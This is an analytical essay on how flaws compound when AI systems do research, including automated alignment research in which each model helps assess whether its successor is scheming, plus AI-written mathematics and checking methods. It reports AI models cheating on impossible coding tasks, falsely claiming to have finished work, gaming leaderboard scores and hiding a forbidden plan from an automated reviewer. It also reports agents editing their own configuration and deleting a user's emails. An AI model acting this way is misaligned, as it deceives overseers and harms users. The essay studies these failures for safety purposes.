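Policy advice is difficult to check because there is often no agreed right answer. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests six models on bills from the Romanian Senate by comparing their reasoning with the official memoranda that explain each bill. This measures whether a model can reconstruct the official case for a bill, which is useful for a parliamentary assistant. But a model could score well by repeating a bad argument. And if officials drafted the memoranda with the same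 models, the scores would rise even if the advice did not improve.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, argues that biased output shapes human decisions, that those decisions produce biased outcomes, and that the outcomes return in the data used to train the next model. The hiring experiment supports the first step, and the policing simulations show how the rest could work in a much simpler system. The commentary also cites studies in which many biases increased from one generation of models to the next. Such a loop would produce that increase, but developers change so much between models that the increase could have other causes.

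None of these studies follows AI-made policy advice through several rounds of adoption, new data and further advice. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) comes closest, with chains of people who solve network puzzles and learn from a player in the previous generation. Some chains start with AI players, so the researchers can test whether a strategy discovered by a machine outlasts its first human users. People could also pass a biased recommendation down such a chain. But the players' actions don't change the puzzles, so the design leaves out the step in which advice changes the evidence for the next round.

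## What if AI systems do the safety research on their successors?

When a bank's forecasts or a city's patrols go wrong, people can usually see the damage later and change course. They might not get that chance if AI systems do the research used to decide whether a more capable AI system is safe to release. This work is part of *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to check whether they do. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers should try hard to hand this work to AI, because human researchers may be too slow and too few to keep up with the systems they study. But an error in that research could lead developers to approve an unsafe model, which would then help with the research on its successor.

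### From one model to the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) details this danger. It describes AI development as a line of agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and to produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work at each step.

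An overall safety assessment can be a formal document, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models rated at a 1% risk of scheming turn out to be scheming. Because Agent N+1 will help assess Agent N+2, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to rely on it.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about an honest mistake that leaves people confident in an unsafe model. They set aside deliberate sabotage by a scheming agent, as well as the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everybody knows it.

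One wrong assessment could be enough, so the argument doesn't require errors to grow. If each handover has a 2% chance of clearing an unsafe model, the chance of at least one mistake in five handovers is about 10%. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to get harder to check as agents design more elaborate experiments. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by half at each handover, the chance of at least one mistake in five is about 24%. These percentages are illustrations, and the paper doesn't estimate the real ones.

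### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. Others have no such test but are still easy to judge, just as almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph even though few people could define what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

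A safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. One is judging how well experimental results apply to the real system. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave. The other task is combining many results that may depend on the same assumptions.

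Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", though they had little evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to find.

Optimisation pressure is probably the most important reason that reviewers may miss mistakes in AI systems' safety research. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 100 papers contain five obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and five subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. This halves the total from ten to five, but reviewers now catch only 18% of the mistakes, down from 50%.

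In this example, about four mistakes get past the reviewers, down from five. So optimisation pressure can make the remaining mistakes harder to find without making undetected mistakes more common. For their number to rise, training would have to create new and more persuasive errors, or the agents would have to write more papers, which seems very likely. With ten times as many papers, 41 mistakes would get through, and hurried reviewers might miss even more.

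AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could then infer the test's purpose from the file name, which a reviewer might not think to check. Three reasons remain. AI models share blind spots, as the measurements described earlier show. The body of evidence may become too large for anyone to see how its parts depend on each other. Research on very capable systems may also use concepts people can't follow.

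Only some of this rests on evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models can present bad work as good. But the figures include only cases that researchers detected, so they are weak evidence about errors that nobody detects. The claim that AI errors in alignment research will be harder to catch than human ones is a prediction, and the paper doesn't compare the two on the same research.

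### How one bad metric spreads

A single flaw can affect a whole body of research if it lies in the measure that researchers use to compare their results. One such measure is "performance gap recovered", which tests how well a strong model learns from a weaker teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers, and it scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers. It has then recovered

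(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75%

of the gap. Human researchers invented this metric, and AI agents have since worked to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own metrics eventually, and argue that any flaw in one would pass to all later research that optimises against it.

Suppose an agent designs an honesty score that counts hedging as honesty, so a model gains points whenever it adds "I may be wrong". Other agents then try 150 training methods and keep the one with the highest score. If the methods vary as much in hedging as in honesty, and the two are unrelated, about half of the winner's lead over the average method will typically come from hedging. The next group of agents starts from the winning method and tries to raise the same score.

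Every experiment in this chain could have correct code and statistics, so a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find no errors. Retracting any one paper would leave the score in use. Bowkis and colleagues don't report a case of this happening, but it requires only a flawed measure and agents that are good at raising scores on it.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if every paper is correct. Suppose Agent N runs ten tests for scheming on Agent N+1. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. Agent N+1 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the tests, and it passes all ten.

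If the tests are independent, an unsafe model has a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of doing this. The probability that the model is unsafe is therefore

(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every model passes every test. An unsafe model's chance of passing all ten is then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10.1%, and the probability that the model is unsafe is

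0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%.

The risk is more than 90 times as high, although the test results are the same. More tests of this kind would barely help, since even 100 passes would only lower the risk to 9.1%. But one more pass on a test that doesn't rely on the assumption would lower it to 4.8%, even if an unsafe model would pass that test half the time.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without the numbers. In theirs, ten papers all rely on the *persona selection model*, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the human-like characters it learned during training. A reviewer could spot that dependence if the papers stated it, but an assumption everyone takes for granted may not appear in any of them. Results can also fail together when an AI gains a new ability. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable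 at once.

The arithmetic is certain, but it relies on the 10% figure, which is the chance that the whole field is wrong about something it hasn't thought to question. There is no obvious way to measure that chance.

### Two proposals for a safe handover

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only need to check whether a number has gone up. In what he calls "normal science", they can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and often fail to agree.

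He expects the experimental part of alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, and suggests automating it first. The automated researchers could then improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people with AI help find them. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, before relying on it for problems nobody can check.

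Carlsmith accepts that an overall case for safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement, and that developers might not get a second attempt if the case contains a mistake. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much conceptual work the early steps require. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans without major conceptual advances, and he would have people continue to supervise it.

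*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) considers a handover in which human supervision eventually stops mattering. In the comments, Clymer describes a chain that starts with an AI that faithfully imitates a trusted researcher doing three months of work. This AI builds and checks a successor that can do six months of work, and that successor builds and checks one that can do a year's work. Because each step is small, each AI mainly has to make sure that its successor isn't faking good behaviour.

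Clymer agrees that errors might compound if no one watched for them, but expects faithful copies of a careful researcher to watch for them. He compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. A varied group of copies might go wrong in different ways and correct each other. He says he doesn't know whether this would work.

The agents would need a fixed standard against which to correct their judgement. Suppose each handover shifts their judgement by one point in the same direction. If they correct half of the total shift after each handover, the remaining shift always stays below one point. But if they compare each successor only with its immediate predecessor and accept a one-point change as normal, the total shift reaches 20 points after 20 handovers.

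Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such plans, asked how training could produce better advice than its raters can recognise. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away and gives prizes to essays that reassure its judges. An AI trained on the judges' ratings would learn to reassure them too. Clymer replied that he expected developers to train mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Another commenter pointed out that this relies on good performance carrying over to tasks without checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that people can't measure whether a skill has carried over to a task they can't evaluate.

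### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, hallucination and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

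For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared their code and results on a forum and a leaderboard. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. Improving from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for instance, would close half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

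The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150.

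Another experiment was closer to the chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training. But Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours trying to raise the same kind of audit score, so the result is weak evidence about failures that the audit doesn't cover.

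### Were the targets easy to measure?

They were, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. People picked the failures and the benchmarks and interpreted the results. The agents did the work in between, where they could use a score to check whether they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues cite the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and say that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. So the study shows that AI can do a valuable part of alignment research, but it doesn't answer the objection about the rest.

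When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which supports the worry about flawed metrics and suggests that using several different metrics can reduce the problem. The agents also tended to converge on one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same broad family of training methods. A mistaken assumption behind such an approach would affect nearly all the work on that failure. But on two other failures, the agents switched approach when a different one scored better.

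The researchers also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the true rate could be higher if the model misses some of its own cheating.

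Early successes like these could also be dangerous. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AI researchers might seem fine at first and make people complacent, with little margin for error if the methods later fail.

### Is there room for trial and error?

Bowkis and colleagues rely on the premise that alignment research can't depend on trial and error. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistake in alignment, they argue, could lead a developer to release a misaligned system that might cause a catastrophe before anyone found the error. They cite Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note on tasks that are "unsafe to verify". According to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, work that makes AI more capable doesn't have this problem because developers can measure its success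 by revenue and recover from a failure.

Nobody can safely find out whether a very powerful system would seize control by giving it the opportunity, but people can learn a lot before that point. Carlsmith says that before he hands a knife to an acquaintance called Bob, he can be confident Bob won't stab him, because he has seen how Bob behaves in other situations.

Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. They also suggest testing agents on research finished too recently to be in their training data, so that researchers can check the agents' work against known results. Both give developers a chance to find and correct errors safely. The premise therefore doesn't hold for all alignment research. It applies only to errors that show no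 sign until a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, and nobody knows how common those will be.

A test that reveals scheming does not fix it. If the developer then trains the model until it passes, the model may have become safe or may only have learned to pass. A commenter on Clymer's post called this difficulty the core of the alignment problem. Another replied that using such tests to accept or reject models is much less risky than training models on them, though it may not solve the problem.

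A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose one training method in five produces a safe model, and a test passes every safe model and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries an unrelated method, the first model to pass has a

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

chance of being safe, however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead trains the models on the test, and the unsafe ones learn to pass 90% of the time without becoming any safer, a pass means only a 22% chance. Real cases will often fall in between, because researchers who see which methods passed will try similar ones next.

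Anthropic has based major parts of its safety research on the related hypothesis that a model is very likely to be aligned if developers keep correcting it and trying again until no sign of misalignment emerges. Anthropic says it is not certain of this. The likelihood depends on whether the checks fail independently. In the example above, adding a second test with the same pass rates would raise the chance that an accepted model is safe from 71% to 96% if the two tests' errors were unrelated. If the same unsafe models passed both tests, the chance would stay at 71%.

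## What stops errors from accumulating, and what does it cost?

A remedy can make new flaws rarer, catch more flaws before anything reuses them, make new work depend less on old work, or remove a bad artifact after it has started causing damage. The simple model of inherited flaws suggests how much each of the first three helps. In that model, with three sources per artifact and a 50% catch rate, about 39% of artifacts end up flawed.

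Halving the rate of new flaws barely changes that figure. If a flaw in a source damages the new artifact only half the time, the flawed share drops to 8%. If the checker misses half as many flaws, the share drops to 4%. Lowering the rate of new flaws helps mainly in systems where inherited flaws already die out, because the flawed share then falls roughly in proportion to that rate.

### Fewer new flaws

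Shao and colleagues tried two remedies of this kind on the self-evolving agents described earlier. One was an extra round of safety training for a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained itself on its own coding problems. The model's share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

They also added an instruction to pay attention to safety to the picking step of the workflow that writes three answers and picks one. Refusals of requests for malicious code rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, compared with 36.3% before the workflow changed. This is a weak result, because at least one of the three answers was probably a refusal much more often than that. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three is a refusal in 74% of cases. The real figure is probably lower, since all three answer the same request. A fixed rule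 to refuse whenever any of the three answers is a refusal would work better than an instruction, but it would also refuse more harmless requests.

A better way to prevent flaws is to remove the opportunity for them, as developers do when they hide test scores from an AI scientist system until the end.

### Voting at every step

Repeated attempts can remove random errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without making an error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER split the task into single moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and chose the move by vote.

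Suppose a model picks the right move 99% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. The system keeps asking until one move is k votes ahead. The wrong move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 99^k).

With k = 1, the system would make about 10,500 mistakes in the whole puzzle. With k = 3 it would make about one, and with k = 4 it would have a 99% chance of making none. Each increase in k requires about one more call per move and divides the risk by 99.

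MAKER also succeeded under a weaker rule, in which the first move to collect k votes wins. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so nearly all the model calls were made in those three rounds. MAKER therefore needed only about three calls per move to make a million correct moves in a row.

The method needs steps small enough for answers to match exactly. Two agents clearly agree if they move the same disk to the same peg, but if they each write a paper on the same data, the papers will never be identical. Somebody has to decide whether the papers reach the same conclusion, and that judgement can be wrong too.

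Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time and one particular wrong move 60% of the time, the wrong move wins the vote 77% of the time with k = 3 and 98% with k = 10, so a larger k makes the error more likely. A few moves in the experiment took many more rounds than the rest, which the paper says could be a cause for concern.

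### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can catch even the mistakes a model makes every time, because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a proof in full, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules.

OpenAI has provided a large test of what this adds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unchecked results might be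 wrong.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying dependencies. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

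This is a real but small case of one error bringing down several AI-written papers. The error affected two dependent papers, all three came out on the same day, and nothing suggests that the error got worse as it passed from one to the next. Three out of 722 isn't an error rate, because nobody outside OpenAI has had time to read most of the collection.

Reviews since then have been mixed. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician, Hector Pasten, noted that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

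Some of the writing is so poor that human review may not make up for the missing Lean proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If experts can't follow a proof and no program has checked it, later work that builds on it depends entirely on the model having been right.

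### What a proof checker can't confirm

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains several ways a Lean proof can still mislead people. A file may add an axiom that assumes something it should have proved. It may also use the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step and everything built on it. Software can list the axioms behind a theorem, so both problems are fairly easy to find.

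It's harder to tell whether the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose a model writes this in Lean as "for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2". This is easy to prove, because p and q can be the same prime. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't help prove the conjecture.

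A related problem affects OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the written paper may be relying on something Lean never checked.

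Formal proof therefore catches nearly 100% of logic errors but a much smaller share of translation errors. In the model of inherited flaws, translation errors would slowly come to make up most of those that remain. The practical gain is still large, because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and reviewers can spend their time on the statement. But the method doesn't extend to most science, and a proof checker could not have detected, for example, that the protein study split its patients too late.

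### Checking material from outside

An agent's mistakes may come from material it found elsewhere. When Shao and colleagues told agents to assess a software project's safety before turning it into a tool, Qwen3-235B's refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%. This was by far the largest effect among their remedies. But all 371 projects in the test were malicious, so the result doesn't show how many harmless ones the instruction would make an agent refuse. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, scanning the code before saving it and having a language model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check might have caught the privacy tool that left ages and postcodes in medical records.

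In science, missing evidence may matter more than bad evidence. Chauhan proposes databases of failed experiments that AI systems can search, where each entry gives the hypothesis, method, outcome, effect size, confidence interval and source. Even one record of a failure can do a lot to correct a mistake like the one in the earlier example, where a reader counted three overlapping papers on ego depletion as independent and gave the effect a 75% chance of being real. If that reader also found a failed replication that was ten times as likely to occur if the effect didn't exist, the chance would fall to 23%, even with the three papers still counted as independent.

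Getting people to contribute those records is difficult. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. The list would help mathematicians judge how often the model succeeds, and later systems could use it to identify problems that had been seriously attempted without success.

Chauhan also proposes a score for how well a system handles retracted papers:

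R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support).

If a paper supports its claims with 20 citations and two of them are to retracted papers, with no warning to the reader, it scores 0.9. Software could calculate this from public lists of retractions. Chauhan expects a typical system to score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score would be informative mainly on disputed topics. A paper that rests entirely on one retracted study still scores 0.98 if it adds 49 sound citations on side issues, and a paper that cites nothing scores a perfect 1. The score would be more useful for flagging possible problems than as a training target.

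### Overseers that change with the system

Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The earlier reviewer that flagged 78% of faulty AI scientist projects and 30% of sound ones illustrates what this might achieve. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, it would send 348 to human experts, saving them almost two-thirds of their time. But the experts would never see the 22 faulty projects it missed.

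Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that keep learning as the system produces new kinds of work, and that may themselves be open-ended. This is appealing because a fixed checker would probably become less useful over time. But an overseer that learns from the system's output could acquire the system's blind spots, just as a biased verifier can pull a model towards the verifier's errors in repeated training. The overseer would need regular contact with experiments or human decisions that the system can't influence. Nobody has shown that such an overseer can keep up with the system, and the same question is open for plans to have AI systems supervise alignment research.

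### Relying less on earlier work

A system can also limit the damage by relying less on its archive. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and to decide each case independently. The coding agent's refusals of malware requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before it had any memories. In the 40 hand-written cases, the share in which agents put past success ahead of people's interests fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero without memories. In both tests, the instruction undid a little over a quarter of the damage. That's worthwhile for one extra instruction, but the agents still need something stronger.

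Keeping the original data in every round of model training works on a similar principle, because it reduces the influence of each new batch. Filtering what the system can reuse does too. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could decide which artifacts pass into the next round, so that a system could explore freely but build only on approved work.

Their other proposals limit how far the system may go. A novelty budget caps how much each artifact can differ from the last one, so that reviewers can keep up. But small changes add up, and a budget that lets a measure of complexity rise by 5% per generation allows a 2.7-fold rise in 20 generations. A stricter version would keep the system within a fixed distance of behaviour that people already know to be safe. This would stop the drift, but the system would probably stop producing surprises and so cease to be open-ended. Sheth and colleagues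 present all of these as directions for research and haven't tested them.

### Finding every descendant of a bad artifact

Some flaws will still get through, and someone then has to find everything built on them. The table extends the protein example by showing which artifacts the system read when it made each new one, and which of those it cited.

| Artifact | Made after reading | Cites |
|---|---|---|
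| Protein panel | Patient data | Patient data |
| Mechanism study | Panel | Panel |
| Labels for 5,000 samples | Panel, blood samples | Panel, blood samples |
| Classifier | Labels | Labels |
| Screening advice | Panel, mechanism study, classifier | Panel, mechanism study, classifier |
| List of diseases to study next | Mechanism study | Nothing |
| Plan for a second panel | List of diseases | List of diseases |
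| Guide to storing blood samples | Blood samples | Blood samples |

We can find the panel's descendants by starting with everything the system made after reading it, which is the mechanism study, the labels and the screening advice. Anything made from those also counts, which adds the classifier and the list of diseases. The plan for a second panel was made from the list, so it is the sixth descendant. The storage guide isn't a descendant of the panel.

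Someone who followed only the citations would find four. The list of diseases cites nothing, although the mechanism study influenced it, so both the list and the plan would stay in the archive. A useful log therefore has to record everything in the system's context, including memories and search results, and the exact version of each. It also has to record the model's version, code and settings, and which artifacts entered any training set. If engineers trained a new model on the 5,000 labels, everything that model produced would be a descendant too, and deleting the labels wouldn't change the model.

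The simplest response is a rollback, which would restore the archive to its state before the panel appeared but would also delete the storage guide. A selective removal would keep the guide and redo only the six descendants, starting with the labels and the mechanism study. Some of the work in those six may still be usable. The mechanism study, for instance, may contain sound laboratory measurements even if its conclusion is worthless.

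Delaying the removal of bad artifacts quickly increases how much other work must be discarded. Suppose one artifact in 100 is bad and each new one relies on three from the previous generation, chosen at random. After two generations, 9% of new artifacts have a bad ancestor, and after five generations 91% do. Removing every descendant listed in a log would then mean discarding almost the whole archive. To avoid this, the log would have to record which claims each artifact actually used, which is much harder than recording what the system read.

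Real systems often lack even simple records. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A version history would make it easy to restore the file, though not to undo what the agent had done in the meantime. In another reported case, an agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and started deleting a user's emails. Rollback would help in that case only if someone had kept a backup.

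OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its mathematics manuscripts public when it corrects them. Chauhan proposes that journals and conferences require a "corpus card" for work by AI systems. The card would state the system's sources, how many null results they include, how the system treats retracted papers, and whether it can use its own papers as evidence. In Chauhan's sample card, it can't until a person has audited them.

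### Why reruns may not settle the cause

A log shows that the system read the panel, but not whether the panel made a difference. The natural test is to rerun the system without the panel, but Sheth and colleagues explain why this is difficult in open-ended systems. Such a system has no fixed goal to return to, people may be unable to recreate the feedback it received during the run, and a small change can completely change what it does next. If the rerun produces a different paper, the reason may be the missing panel or chance.

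Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. Suppose the system recommends screening in 70% of runs with the panel and 40% without it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 40 runs of each kind. Explore Science's system used $114 of computing per paper. At that rate, it would cost about $9,000 for the 80 runs needed to establish how one artifact influenced one recommendation. This is affordable for national screening advice but not for every entry in an archive.

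### Can a system be fast, novel and safe?

Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They describe this as a structural feature of open-ended AI and give OpenClaw as an example.

Suppose a system writes 100 papers a day and its reviewers can check 20. It can hold back the other 80, build on them unchecked, or write less original papers that are easier to check. Whichever it chooses, it gives up one corner of the triangle. But this conflict comes from the shortage of reviewers, and it would disappear if checking became five times as fast. So the triangle fairly describes a system with limited capacity for checking, but "necessarily" is too strong.

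Whether better checks slow the system also depends on whether speed is measured by all artifacts or only sound ones. In the case from the start, about 61 of every 100 artifacts are sound with a 50% catch rate, and about 98 are with an 80% catch rate. If the better checks cut output by a third, the system would make 67 artifacts instead of 100, but about 65 of them would be sound, slightly more than the 61 it would make with the weaker checks.

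The time needed for checking varies widely. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, so checking added about 19% to the time. Human review takes far longer. FunSearch, a system that searches for better programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. If a person spent one minute reviewing each iteration, the work would take about eight working years. Open-ended search on that scale is practical only where a computer can do nearly all of the checking.

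### Objections to restraint

Some researchers argue that open-ended search makes AI safer because it can generate attacks and unusual situations that no human tester would have thought of, which engineers can use to strengthen a model. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important benefit, but reply that the same process can produce failures outside anything people have evaluated. Both can be true, because the benefit comes mostly from using the search to find weaknesses in a fixed model, which engineers can then correct. When a search keeps rewriting its own tools, it changes the system, which then needs testing again.

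Others expect groups of agents to develop cooperative habits and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues respond that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of long-term safety. The small grid-world programs described earlier partly support the optimistic view, since about three-quarters of the runs that became less safe later recovered without oversight. The others did not recover, and such failures could do serious harm in medicine or policy.

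The most serious objection is that restrictions on open-ended AI would prevent valuable discoveries, perhaps without stopping the failures. Sheth and colleagues reply that limits should depend on the field, with much more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery, where a failure may be severe or irreversible. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much freedom to allow in fields such as mathematics, where a false result harms nobody directly yet can mislead everyone who builds on it.

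Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked results among the 722 manuscripts first. If Sutherland is right that most of the others are correct or fixable, holding them back would have delayed many true results to keep out a smaller number of false ones. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who said the release began a new era, might think that delay was not worthwhile.

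Publishing a result and building on it are separate decisions. OpenAI could publish everything, mark each manuscript as checked or unchecked, and stop its own models from using the unchecked ones as premises. Mathematicians could start reading immediately, and an undetected sign error would stay in one paper. But the models would have to wait for a proof or a reviewer before taking the next step.
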